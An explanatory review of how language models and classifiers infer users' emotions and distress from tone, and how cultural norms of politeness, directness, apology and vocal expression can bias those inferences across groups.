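# Cultural bias in how language models infer users' emotional state from tone

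## What it means for a model to read emotion from tone

Emotion inference means judging a person's emotional state from what they wrote or said. Large language models, the programs behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to do this because they are trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. What a person writes next depends partly on how that person feels.

A model can infer a user's emotional state from the content of a message and from its tone. A user who writes that her dog died this morning is probably sad, however she phrases it. Tone is the way a message is expressed, through wording, hedging, punctuation and swearing in text, or pitch, loudness and rhythm in speech. Accuracy matters most in distress detection, which means judging whether a person is suffering psychologically, how severely, and whether they may be at risk of self-harm.

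Tone is an unreliable guide to emotion because its conventions vary between groups. "Send me the file today" is a curt order in some offices and an ordinary request in others. Linguists who work on politeness theory have described such differences for decades. A model that has learned one group's conventions may mistake another group's normal manner for anger, or its restraint for calm. The question of cultural bias is whether such mistakes affect some groups more than others.

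### Three places where the inference happens

A model can read emotion from tone internally, as it produces a reply. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions, recorded the network's internal activity on those stories, and averaged it for each emotion. This gave them a measurable pattern for each emotion that they could look for in other text. They then tested eight messages where the user's feeling differs from the feeling of a sensible reply, such as a complaint that the last answer was useless. Readings at the end of the user's message barely correlated with readings just before the reply (r = 0.11), so the network carries information about the user's apparent emotion that is distinct from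 the emotional tone of the coming reply.

Eight English messages with fairly plain wording can't show whether the reading is accurate for people who write less plainly. Another test by the same team suggests that the reading can depend on what a message says as well as its tone. When a user cheerfully reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, the pattern for "terrified" was stronger than at a safe dose.

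OpenAI trains ChatGPT to make this kind of inference. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes teaching the assistant to pick up subtle signs of risk that build over a conversation. A second model writes short "safety summaries" that ChatGPT can use in later conversations, so a misreading in one conversation could affect later ones.

A safety classifier, by contrast, is a separate model that scores a conversation for a risk and triggers an action when the score passes a threshold. In December 2025, Anthropic described one such classifier, a small model that scans active conversations on Claude.ai. When it detects possible suicidal thinking, the site shows a banner that points to crisis lines. Anthropic's published protocol also covers users who want to help someone else and fiction about suicide. A flag is therefore not always a judgment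 about the user's own state, which matters when counting false alarms.

Companies also run emotion classifiers over logs of past conversations. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed more than 3 million conversations this way. Each of their 25 classifiers is a written question that a language model answers about a conversation or a message. Five broad classifiers look for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence, and a narrower one runs only if a related broad one gives a positive result. If the broad classifier misses a user's loneliness, that user can also be missing from the narrower counts. The team analysed only conversations in English, and studied voice conversations through transcripts, which leave out pitch and loudness. Because the replies have already been sent, classification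 errors don't affect the individual user, but they distort what the company knows about its users in general.

### Where a cultural norm can enter

Training text is the earliest point where cultural bias can enter a model. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026) compared small models that differed only in the kinds of text they were trained on. Each model rated the distress in Reddit posts as none, mild, or moderate and above. The model trained on the full mix of text rated 39% of posts "none" and 51% "mild". The version without Reddit text rated 99% "mild", and the version without computer code rated 96% "none". The paper describes the test as exploratory, models of this size rate distress badly in any case, and removing code is hardly a cultural change. Still, a model's severity scale, which nobody sets by hand, clearly depends on its training text.

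Next, somebody has to choose the emotion categories. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (Turdubaeva and Lee, 2026) gave six models a fixed list of seven: anger, fear, sadness, joy, disgust, guilt and shame. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) offered 27 plus "neutral", and let annotators answer "unrecognizable". A model limited to the list of seven has to mislabel relief or homesickness. Turdubaeva and Lee found that the models repeatedly confused shame and guilt, and often relabelled anger, disgust and shame as sadness. Some of this is model error, but some may come from the list. Turdubaeva and Lee note that shame and guilt are often intertwined in collectivist societies, so separate labels can impose a distinction that the writer never made.

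People then label examples with these categories, and a conventional classifier learns from the labels. If the annotators mistake bluntness for hostility, the classifier will too. Newer systems can skip that step. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) presents two models that label content by reasoning from the developer's written policy. OpenAI contrasts them with traditional classifiers, which need many labelled examples and must be retrained whenever the policy changes. If the developer publishes its policy, outsiders can at least read and dispute the norms in it.

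Such sentences can favour directness, meaning how openly the wording states what the speaker wants or feels. Aquilina and colleagues quote the reasoning of a small open model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, about a post whose writer had missed an official phone call and wrote "Ugh". According to that reasoning, "mild" requires an explicit mention of a state such as anxiety or sadness, "Ugh" probably falls short, and the label should be "none". Aquilina and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect the computation behind the answer, and "none" may well be right for this post. But someone who expresses suffering by describing bodily symptoms or family troubles, which clinicians call an idiom of distress, could be in a far worse state and still not meet the requirement to name a feeling.

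In the last step, the system acts only if the classifier's score reaches a decision threshold that a developer has set. If members of one group write in a muted style and so score lower at the same level of suffering, a single worldwide threshold will miss more of them. Lowering the threshold for everyone causes more false alarms, a trade-off that OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) acknowledges for rare conditions such as suicidal thinking.

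### What counts as the right answer

A model's reading of emotion can be judged against at least four standards, and they can disagree. Suppose a man writes to an assistant that he has slept badly since his father's funeral, that his stomach hurts, and that it is nothing worth fussing over. If asked in private, he would say he felt desperate. Annotators from his own community see serious grief in the message, while annotators from another country see a stomach complaint. A psychiatrist who interviews him finds normal mourning and no disorder. A model that reports nothing of concern is wrong by his own account and by the in-group labels (annotations by members of the writer's own community), but right by the outsiders' labels and, if the clinical question is whether he has a disorder, by the psychiatrist's finding.

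The gap between self-report and other people's labels is large even within one country. Li and colleagues asked 123 social media users in the United States to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, then collected labels from other people and from five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agreement with the users' own labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and spurious labels, annotators who shared the user's age group, gender and race reached 0.32, and those who differed on at least two of these reached 0.28. The language models did better than both groups, at 0.40, which is still poor. The study is a less direct test of reading felt emotion, because users labelled what they believed the post expressed, which is closer to what they meant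 to convey than to what they felt.

*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) came closer to measuring felt emotion. It tested models trained on observers' labels of podcast speech, using English monologues whose speakers had rated themselves immediately afterwards. For activation, the scale from calm to excited, the audio model reached a concordance of 0.48 with observers' ratings (1 would be perfect agreement) but only 0.03 with the speakers' own. For valence, the scale from negative to positive, concordance with self-report was higher, at roughly 0.3 for most of the models. The activation result is a problem for voice products because activation is the dimension that sound conveys best. When such a model labels a speaker "excited", it may predict fairly well what a listener would say while providing almost no evidence of how the speaker feels.

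Written service conversations show a similar gap. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found that participants' self-reports and outside annotators' labels agreed at about 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. In one recurring mismatch, participants reported annoyance but annotators read them as neutral.

Self-report is not a gold standard. In a second set of recordings that El-Tawil and colleagues used, actors rated themselves after watching their own performance. Their ratings agreed with observers' far more closely than the monologue speakers' ratings had. Agreement on activation was 0.56, whereas the monologue speakers had shown none. El-Tawil and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to when the speakers rated themselves. People may also hold back on a questionnaire for the same reasons they do in conversation. Every society has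 display rules, which are norms about which emotions people may show, to whom and how strongly.

In-group labels avoid some of these problems, but they measure how a community reads a post, not the state of the person who wrote it. Aquilina and colleagues recruited 321 raters in the United States to judge posts from six Reddit forums, for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers. Raters from the matching group agreed with their community's overall distress label only slightly more often than outsiders did (82.3% versus 80.5%). Some gaps were larger. In a random sample of posts from the veterans' forum, outsiders saw a request for support in 86.3% of cases and veterans in 62.7%, though this difference fell just short of significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Only the in-group raters knew which forum a post came from, so the effect of shared identity can't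 be separated from the effect of knowing that context.

Clinical assessment is the obvious standard for whether someone has a disorder, but clinicians can disagree too. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists whether ChatGPT's replies in mental health conversations were acceptable, they agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. They were judging replies, not diagnosing users, but the figure gives some idea of how much experts differ on this sort of material.

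### When a difference between groups is bias

Once there is an agreed standard of truth, the definition of bias is short. Let y be a person's true state, with y = 1 for distress and y = 0 for its absence. Let s be the model's score, t the threshold, and g the group to which the person belongs. Two error rates matter:

False positive rate for group g: P(s ≥ t | y = 0, g)

False negative rate for group g: P(s < t | y = 1, g)

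The false positive rate is the share of people without distress whom the system flags, and the false negative rate is the share of people with distress whom it misses. The system is biased if either rate differs between two groups.

A difference in average scores between groups does not by itself show bias. If a flood destroys half the houses in one region, messages from there will score higher for distress because more of the writers are in distress, and even a perfect classifier would show that gap. Two groups can also have identical averages while the system raises false alarms in one and misses real cases in the other. Only comparing people in the same true state separates the model's errors from real differences in prevalence, the share of each group that is in that state.

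In the forum study by Aquilina and colleagues, the open-weight models (models that anyone can download) over-estimated distress in 40 to 42% of ratings for the forums of women, non-binary people and veterans, and in 27% for the men's forum. A model can only over-estimate distress in a post that the community rated "none" or "mild", and 66.5% of the veterans' posts were in that range, against 60% of the men's. Among those posts, the over-estimation rate was about 45% for the men and 60 to 63% for the veterans. The veterans' rate was about 1.5 times the men's before this correction and 1.3 to 1.4 times after it, so the mix of posts explains only part of the difference.

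The definition also depends on the accuracy of y. If the "true" labels come from outsiders who misread a group the same way the model does, the error rates can be equal across groups and the audit will miss the bias.

### Culture, nationality, language and dialect

The group g needs to be defined as carefully as y. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (2022) describes culture as the way of life of a collective group of people, which distinguishes them from other groups. Nationality is membership of a state. A dialect is a variety of a language, such as African American English, which is rule-governed and spoken in many African American communities. Culture, nationality, language and dialect overlap, but people who share one may differ in the others. For example, *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) notes that a question in Spanish could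 come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires.

Most studies nonetheless use one of these as a proxy for another. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024) surveyed 90 papers and found that nearly all of them represented culture by region, language or both. The pattern continues in the papers that *CultureMINE* (2026) covers, of which 72.8% use language as the main proxy, 22.2% use geography and 5% use something else. Convenience explains much of this, since researchers can usually identify a message's language but seldom have a description of the writer's upbringing. Some researchers state the assumption openly. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) treats each language as a proxy for its dominant culture, acknowledges that this favours France over Senegal, and suggests prompting in dialect as a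 partial remedy.

Countries are also unreliable as units of culture. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises one benchmark for grouping Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label and another for equating Arabic with "Middle Eastern culture".

Turdubaeva and Lee's experiment relies on several stand-ins. The writers were students who described emotional events for a survey in the 1990s, and the models read their accounts in English translation. Persona prompts, which told the model to answer as a person from a given country, stood in for the readers' culture. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 0.62 on events from China to 0.80 on events from Austria and Malawi, while its average accuracy varied only between 0.72 and 0.75 across personas. The writer's country evidently mattered more than the persona's. The data don't show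 whether the low accuracy on events from China reflects Chinese norms of expression, the translation, or the particular students who filled in the survey.

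## Politeness and directness across cultures: theory and field evidence

Linguists have gathered evidence on norms of expression since the 1970s, though mostly from requests and apologies and seldom from expressions of emotion. The most influential theory comes from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's *Politeness: Some Universals in Language Usage*, published as a long essay in 1978 and as a book in 1987. They compared English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico, and argued that the same reasoning underlies polite speech in all three.

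### Brown and Levinson's theory

The theory starts from face, the public self-image that people protect for themselves and for others. Negative face is the wish to act without interference, and positive face is the wish for other people's approval. Many ordinary acts threaten one or the other, and Brown and Levinson call them face-threatening acts. A request intrudes on the hearer's freedom, a complaint withholds approval from the hearer, and a speaker who apologizes loses some approval.

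Someone who wants a colleague to redo a chart has five strategies to choose from, which Brown and Levinson rank from the least cautious to the most:

1. Bald on record, with no softening: "Redo the chart."
2. Positive politeness, which appeals to friendship or shared aims: "You're good at these. Shall we give the chart another go?"
3. Negative politeness, which leaves the hearer a way out: "Sorry to ask, but could you possibly redo the chart?"
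4. Off record, a hint that the speaker could later disown: "The chart looks a little crowded."
5. Saying nothing.

The weightier the threat, the further down the list a speaker should go. Brown and Levinson compute the weight as a sum:

W = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R

D is the social distance between speaker S and hearer H, P is the power that H has over S, and R is how large an imposition the act is in that culture. A student who asks a professor for a lift to the airport faces high values on all three and will probably hedge a lot, whereas someone who wants a sibling to pass the salt can ask directly.

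Brown and Levinson describe how a speaker chooses words. A reader who wants to know the speaker's mood has to work backward from the wording, and cultural differences can make that inference wrong. Suppose a man who is calm asks a colleague to resend a file. Brown and Levinson gave no units, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Distance counts for 2, power for 1 and, in his office, the imposition (R) for 1, so he words the message for a total of 4. His colleague grew up where the same imposition counts for 4, so she expects wording that suits a total of 7. She finds the message too blunt and may decide that he is annoyed, although the three-point gap comes entirely from the difference in R.

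### Objections and replies

Lim writes in *Brown and Levinson's Politeness Framework and Studies on Politeness in the 1990s* that critics objected most to the claim that the theory holds everywhere. Haugh and Kádár (2013), in *Understandings of Politeness*, count the Japanese linguists Sachiko Ide and Yoshiko Matsumoto among the critics who saw an ethnocentric bias in the theory.

Ide argued that much Japanese politeness is *wakimae*, or discernment, in which people speak as others expect of someone in their place, rather than picking a strategy to get something done. Matsumoto gave the example of remarking that today is Saturday, which threatens nobody's face but still requires a speaker of Japanese to choose a verb form that fits the relationship with the listener. If Ide and Matsumoto are right, many polite forms carry information about the relationship and almost none about the speaker's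 feelings. A furious employee and a contented one may use the same honorifics to a director.

Matsumoto also questioned whether negative face matters as much in Japan as the theory assumes. Japanese speakers commonly greet new acquaintances with a phrase that roughly means "please treat me favourably". The phrase is courteous because it acknowledges the other person's higher position, yet the formula treats it as an imposition on a stranger, which should call for caution.

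Gu Yueguo argued in 1990 that Chinese politeness is a matter of moral norms as well as individual wants. One of his maxims is to denigrate oneself and elevate the other person. Chen (2021) cites a study by Liu and You that found a similar pattern when students reviewed one another's homework. Native English speakers tended to sugar-coat their criticism, while Chinese learners of English preferred to deprecate themselves. A reader who doesn't know this convention of self-deprecation could mistake it for low self-esteem.

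Anna Wierzbicka's *Different cultures, different languages, different speech acts* (1985) compares Polish with English. English speakers avoid the bare imperative in many places where Polish speakers use it freely. Wierzbicka linked this difference to cultural values, such as warmth and spontaneity among Polish speakers and respect for distance among English speakers. In her view, the logic Brown and Levinson considered universal was partly a description of English habits.

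Bergman and Kasper (1991), in *The Interlanguage of Apologizing*, raise another objection, which has little to do with culture. The theory classifies both requests and compliments as threats to the hearer's negative face, yet speakers usually soften requests and intensify compliments. Bergman and Kasper suggest that a less "paranoid" theory, in which speakers also act to support the hearer, would work better. Under such a theory, apologies and thanks belong with compliments, as acts that people tend to strengthen ("I'm terribly sorry").

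Defenders of Brown and Levinson's theory have replied in several ways. Leech and Larina's *Politeness* quotes Brown and Levinson's 1978 statement that the application of their principles differs systematically across cultures and across groups within a culture. Leech and Larina take a similar position, though they would not insist on "universal principles". Dimitrova-Galaczi's *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness* argues that some of the dispute comes from confusing the everyday sense of politeness with the technical one. Penelope Brown herself, in *Politeness strategies and the attribution of intentions*, used conventional irony among Tzeltal speakers to argue that politeness lies in conveying a polite intention, not in the linguistic form.

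These replies save the general framework, but if each culture sets its own values for distance, power and imposition, the formula fits almost any pattern after the fact and is of little use to a reader who doesn't know those values. Whether or not the principles are universal, nobody can infer a writer's mood from the wording without knowing what is normal for that writer.

### How direct people are

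The largest early attempt to measure what is normal was the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project, which Shoshana Blum-Kulka, Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper led in the 1980s with colleagues in several countries. They used a discourse-completion test, a questionnaire of short written dialogues with one line missing. In one dialogue, a student has left the kitchen in a mess after a party and his flatmate needs it for cooking. The respondent writes what the flatmate says. University students completed sixteen dialogues, each in their own language, with eight calling for a request and eight for an apology.

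Coders then placed every request on a nine-level scale of directness. The scale runs from plain imperatives ("Clean up the kitchen") through statements of obligation or desire ("You'll have to move your car") and conventional formulas ("Could you clean up the kitchen?") to mild hints that don't mention what the speaker wants. The researchers grouped the nine levels into direct requests, conventionally indirect requests and hints.

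Speakers of Argentinian Spanish were the most direct of the five groups whose requests the project compared, followed by speakers of Hebrew, Canadian French and German. Australian English speakers were the least direct, with about nine in ten requests indirect, according to CARLA, a language research centre at the University of Minnesota. They also used more softening words, such as "possibly" and "do you think", than speakers of French, Hebrew and Spanish. *Request strategies across languages* (2013), an online summary for language teachers, puts conventional indirectness at over half of requests in both Hebrew and Argentinian Spanish. The groups therefore differed in how often they made direct requests, but even the most direct groups made most of their requests indirectly.

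Chalupnik (2011), in *Realisation of requests and criticisms in Polish and British English*, lists Spanish, Greek, Polish, Russian and Hebrew as languages whose speakers make more direct requests than English speakers do. Ogiermann, in *Politeness and in-directness across cultures*, compared English, German, Polish and Russian and found that people in different cultures interpret the link between indirectness and politeness differently. Some speakers also soften requests more through grammar, and others more through added words. A system that has learned to look for "could" and "would" may overlook other kinds of softener.

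More indirect requests are also not always more polite. In *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests*, Blum-Kulka found that Israeli raters did not consider hints especially polite, although hints are the most indirect requests. She argues that politeness includes a need for clarity, so a speaker who makes the hearer work out the point is imposing in another way. This counts against Brown and Levinson's ranking, which treats hints as more polite than "could you".

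Over many years of comparing German and English, House described German speakers as tending to be more direct and explicit than English speakers, more focused on content than on the person addressed, and less reliant on fixed routines. Her apology data, which Bergman and Kasper reproduce, show a mild form of this tendency. British respondents used an explicit formula such as "I'm sorry" in 80% of cases and German respondents in 69%. The British intensified the apology ("terribly sorry") in 40% of cases and the Germans in 31%. The two groups admitted responsibility at similar rates, 70% for the British and 66% for the Germans.

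Germans who answered in English intensified 48% of their apologies and took responsibility in 80%, more than either the British or the Germans writing in German. This matters for an assistant that receives English from all over the world, because learners may overshoot the norms of their second language. How Germans write in German is therefore a poor guide to how they will sound in English.

### How a listener comes to hear an emotion

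In 1983, the British linguist Jenny Thomas named these misunderstandings cross-cultural pragmatic failure and distinguished two kinds. In pragmalinguistic failure, the speaker and hearer attach different force to the same phrase. Her best-known example is a Russian who answers "Of course" when someone asks whether a restaurant is good. The Russian equivalent is a friendly yes, but an English listener takes it to mean that the question was stupid. In sociopragmatic failure, the two people disagree about the social facts, such as how much of an imposition it is to ask for a lift. They assign different values to D, P and R, as in the example of the resent file.

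Thomas also observed that hearers seldom attribute pragmatic failure to language. They recognize a speaker with bad grammar as a learner, but they take an unsuitable tone as a sign of bad character, particularly when the speaker's grammar is good. Pohl (2004) examined the same problem in Australia, where some German speakers make a poor impression on Anglo-Australians despite speaking fluent English. *Cross-cultural discourse as 'unequal encounter'* (Thomas, 1984) describes how non-native speakers can seem domineering because, to get their meaning across, they sometimes use features that native speakers associate with a superior talking to a subordinate.

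The anthropological linguist John Gumperz studied what he called contextualization cues, small features of speech that indicate how to take what someone is saying. The way a person says "I love that idea" shows whether it is praise or sarcasm, and people's cultural backgrounds shape both how they use such cues and how they interpret them (Center for Intercultural Dialogue, *Contextualization Cues*, 2021).

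Tannen (2005) retells Gumperz's most famous case in *Interactional Sociolinguistics as a resource for Intercultural Pragmatics*. A staff cafeteria at a British airport had recently hired its first servers from India and Pakistan. Supervisors and customers complained that the new staff were "surly and uncooperative", and the servers complained of discrimination. Gumperz recorded exchanges at the counter. When a customer chose meat, all the servers offered gravy with the single word "gravy", but the British servers said it with rising intonation and the South Asian servers with falling intonation. British customers heard the rising version as "Would you like gravy?" and the falling one as something like "This is gravy. Take it or leave it."

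Gumperz then played the recordings to both groups of staff. The British workers said the tapes proved that their colleagues were rude, while the South Asian workers thought they showed prejudice, since everyone was using exactly the same word. The South Asian workers understood the reaction only after a supervisor and an English teacher explained the intonation. They then recalled that their colleagues' intonation had struck them as odd. The supervisors learned that speakers of South Asian languages normally ask such a question with falling intonation.

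The cafeteria case is the closest thing in this literature to a misread emotion. Customers inferred surliness from the pitch at the end of one word without realizing it. Tannen presents intonation as part of the explanation for the complaints. She reports the standard criticism that such work plays down power and outright discrimination, and replies that analysts of conversation treat language as one cause among several. The criticism still partly applies here, because a single case can't show how many of the complaints would have stopped if the servers had changed their intonation.

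### One mild disappointment in three styles

In a constructed example, three users each ask an assistant to summarise a meeting, and the summary omits the decision on the budget. All three are only slightly disappointed. One writes bluntly, one hedges and one apologises out of courtesy. The table shows what a reader would infer about each user if the reader assumed that everyone shared the reader's own norm.

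| Message | Reader used to direct requests | Reader used to hedged requests | Reader used to ritual apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The budget decision is missing. Add it." | Slightly disappointed | Angry | Angry, and looking down on the reader |
| "Thanks, this is useful. I wonder if the budget decision might be worth including?" | Content, with an optional idea | Slightly disappointed | Irritated, and a little brisk |
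| "I'm so sorry to trouble you again. I must have explained it badly. Could the budget decision go in?" | Guilty or anxious | Embarrassed, perhaps worried | Slightly disappointed |

Each reader is right only about people from their own culture, as the diagonal shows. The messages alone would not reveal that the readings of the other two groups are wrong.

Apologies are particularly easy to misread in English. According to Bergman and Kasper, speakers of American English generally use "excuse me" for small breaches of etiquette, such as squeezing past someone, while "I'm sorry" covers a wider range and is typically used when the speaker has hurt or inconvenienced somebody. In Japanese, *sumimasen* is an apologetic formula that people also use when they receive a gift, as a precaution in case they have unknowingly done something wrong. A Japanese writer who translates *sumimasen* as "I'm sorry"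 is expressing a routine courtesy with a phrase that English speakers associate with real offences.

Bluntness is informative when it departs from how the writer normally communicates. If a user who normally hedges suddenly writes "The budget decision is missing. Add it.", she may well be angry. A friend could recognize the change, but a system that sees only that message has no earlier writing to compare it with.

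### Three predictions for models

If a model has learned mainly the norm of hedged requests, the theory and fieldwork suggest it will make three errors. Each is defined by comparing people who are in the same actual emotional state, as a fair test of bias requires.

**Blunt writers look angry.** Among people who are not angry, the model labels more writers from direct communities as angry:

P(labelled angry | not angry, direct norm) > P(labelled angry | not angry, indirect norm)

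**Indirect writers look calm.** Among people who are upset, the model misses more of those from indirect communities:

P(labelled calm | upset, indirect norm) > P(labelled calm | upset, direct norm)

**Ritual apology looks like guilt or distress.** Among people who feel neither, the model flags more of those who apologise or belittle themselves out of courtesy:

P(labelled guilty or distressed | neither, ritual apology) > P(labelled guilty or distressed | neither, no ritual apology)

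The first and third are differences in false positive rates and the second is a difference in false negative rates.

The first error can arise without any hostility in the model's training. Suppose that 10% of writers in each of two communities are angry, and that 60% of angry writers are blunt. Among writers who are not angry, 10% are blunt in the first community and 40% in the second. A blunt message then comes from an angry person 40% of the time in the first community (0.06 out of 0.15) and 14% of the time in the second (0.06 out of 0.42). A model that learned from the first community would assign a 40% chance of anger to blunt messages from both, which is almost three times the correct figure for the second.

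The predictions could fail for a model trained on plenty of text from both communities, since it might learn both rates and pick the right one from the language of the message. The errors should then shrink when people write in their first language and persist when they write in English, which gives fewer clues to their background. Judging from House's learners, the direction of the error might even reverse for some groups, so that the model makes the third error, not the first, with Germans who write in English. A researcher who tested only native-language messages, or only English translations of them, would miss this.

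### Weak points of the field evidence

People don't necessarily say what they write on a questionnaire. Bergman and Kasper compare five studies of apologies, and the results vary widely with the method. British speakers apologised explicitly in 80% of cases on House's questionnaire but only 7% in Anna Trosborg's role plays. Bergman and Kasper attribute the low figure to the situations Trosborg used.

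Part of the gap probably comes from how the percentages were calculated. Trosborg's add up to about 100, as shares of all the apology strategies would, and so do those that Janet Holmes obtained from 183 apologies in everyday New Zealand speech. House's add up to far more than 100, because one apology can contain several strategies. Converted to shares, House's British figure of 80% becomes about 42%, compared with 7% in Trosborg's role plays and 61% in Holmes's natural speech. House's German figure converts to 41%, almost the same as the British one, so method and situation made a far bigger difference than nationality did. Bergman and Kasper think Holmes included ritual apologies, which the questionnaires and role plays left out. That would also raise her figure, and it matters for the third prediction.

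The questionnaire has one advantage over recorded speech as evidence about typed messages, because respondents write a single turn without seeing the other person. But they were imagining a flatmate or a professor, and it is unclear how much distance, power and imposition are involved when the addressee is a program. If all three are close to zero, Brown and Levinson's formula predicts that everyone will be blunt and that the differences between communities will mostly vanish. However, Penelope Brown notes that people readily attribute intentions and goals to non-humans as well as to one another, so they may be polite to a program too. The field studies can't settle this because they covered only humans talking to humans.

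Averages for a country or a language can hide differences within it. *A contrastive study of conventional indirectness in Spanish* compared speakers from Spain and Uruguay. In both countries people were more indirect with those they knew less well, as the formula predicts, but the Uruguayans' requests were more tentative and contained more softening. A single norm for Spanish speakers would therefore be wrong for at least one of these countries, and data from Argentinian students may not represent either. Tannen's research found differences even among speakers of the same language in one country, where other Americans interpreted the conversational style of Jewish New Yorkers as pushy.

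Age is harder to assess, because the speech-act project relied on university students and the figures date from the 1980s. A retired engineer in Buenos Aires or a teenager in Sydney may not write to an assistant the way those students filled in a questionnaire. Bergman and Kasper observed in 1991 that research on apologies had so far dealt with Western languages and cultures, so the early case for Japanese and Chinese norms rested more on linguists' examples than on comparable counts.

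This variation also limits how much it helps to tell a model the writer's country. If a system discounts bluntness from every Israeli user because Hebrew speakers are direct on average, it will mistake directness for anger less often. But it will also miss a possible sign of anger when an Israeli user who normally hedges becomes blunt.

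## Emotion in the voice: experiments with listeners and speech models

Gumperz's cafeteria recordings show that people can mistake an ordinary intonation for surliness, but not how common such mistakes are. Psychologists have measured this by playing emotional recordings to people in several countries and comparing their answers with the emotion each speaker was trying to express.

### How well people read voices from other cultures

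Scherer, Banse and Wallbott (2001), in *Emotion Inferences from Vocal Expression Correlate Across Languages and Cultures*, played 30 recordings to 428 students in nine countries. To make the recordings, four German radio actors imagined situations such as the death of a loved one, then spoke nonsense sentences in character (e.g. "Fee gott laish jonkill gosterr"). The sentences combined syllables from six European languages, so listeners could judge the emotion only from the voice. They chose between anger, fear, joy, sadness and neutral, so guesses would have been correct about 20% of the time.

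Average accuracy was 66%. German listeners reached 74%, Indonesians 52%, and the other seven groups, from Western Europe and the United States, between 62% and 69%. Listeners made similar mistakes in every country, and the error patterns of any two countries correlated at 0.85 on average. But some errors were much more common in Indonesia. Indonesian listeners recognised fear 38% of the time, compared with 74% for Germans, and often mistook it for sadness. They also heard anger in 13% of the neutral recordings, all by German speakers, compared with 5% for German listeners.

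The German lead is probably somewhat inflated. Scherer and colleagues chose the 30 clips from 88 recordings largely because 29 German students had found them unambiguous. All the speakers were German too, so the results can't separate difficulty with German voices from difficulty with this kind of test.

Psychologists call the extra accuracy that people have with their own group's expressions the in-group advantage. To measure it fairly, two groups, A and B, must each judge recordings from both:

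In-group advantage = ½ × [(A judging A + B judging B) − (A judging B + B judging A)]

*Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages* (Geng, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the data for such a comparison. Six Chinese listeners identified 79.5% of emotions in Chinese speech and 73.3% in German speech. Six German listeners identified 91.7% in German speech and 82.6% in Chinese speech. The formula gives an advantage of about 8 percentage points. German recordings alone would have suggested an 18-point advantage for the German listeners, and Chinese recordings alone would have suggested a 3-point disadvantage for the Chinese listeners, because the Germans did better even on Chinese speech. Twelve listeners are too few for a precise estimate, but the example shows how misleading a one-way test can be.

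Reviews of many studies also find an in-group advantage. In *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition*, Elfenbein and Ambady (2002) pooled earlier experiments (97, according to *Cultural differences in vocal emotion recognition*). People everywhere recognized emotions better than chance, and did better still with members of their own national, ethnic or regional group. The advantage was smaller between groups that had more contact, measured partly by telephone traffic. Members of majority groups were worse at judging minorities than minorities were at judging them, so datasets annotated mainly by majority-group members may be less reliable for minority speakers.

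Most of this research concerned faces. Laukka and Elfenbein's *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* later pooled 37 studies of voices alone, with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. Listeners again recognized emotions across cultures at above-chance rates, but were more accurate with speakers from their own culture. This in-group advantage grew with the cultural distance between speaker and listener.

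*The role of motivation and cultural dialects in the in-group advantage* sets out two main explanations for the in-group advantage. People may try harder with their own group, or each culture may have its own "dialect" of emotional expression. A speech model has no group loyalty, so only the second could apply to it. Some evidence from people also favours learned conventions. In *Cultural in-group advantage*, African American, European American, African and European students judged American faces and voices, and the advantage sometimes followed culture, but less often race.

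Recognising emotion in laughter and shouts depends less on learning than recognising it in tone of voice does. In *Speak or shout?*, Pell, Cui and colleagues (2026) played progressively longer pieces of recordings to 25 Chinese and 25 Arab listeners. On average, the listeners settled on an emotion after 417 milliseconds of a wordless vocalisation, but needed 765 milliseconds of speech in their own language. Knowing the language also helped them recognise emotion in speech.

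### When the words and the voice disagree

In ordinary conversation, listeners have words as well as tone, and cultures differ in which of these people find harder to ignore. Kitayama and Ishii (2002), in *Word and voice*, tested this with spoken words whose meaning and tone could clash, such as a pleasant word in a harsh voice. Participants judged either the meaning or the tone and tried to ignore the other. The interference score measures how much the ignored cue slowed them down:

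Interference = average response time when word and voice clash − average response time when they match

A high score means that the listener had trouble ignoring the voice when judging the words, or the words when judging the tone. English speakers had more trouble than Japanese speakers ignoring the words, and Japanese speakers had more trouble ignoring the voice. The words and tones were about equally strong in the two languages, so differences in their strength don't explain this result.

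Ishii, Reyes and Kitayama (2003), in *Spontaneous Attention to Word Content Versus Emotional Tone*, found the same contrast between Americans and Japanese. They then tested Tagalog-English bilinguals in the Philippines, who attended more to tone in both languages. This suggests that the habit comes mostly from culture rather than language. The habit also appears early in life. Yang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Take your word or tone for it?*, played similar word and tone games with 241 children aged four to nine, and the Chinese children paid more spontaneous attention to vocal tone than the European American children.

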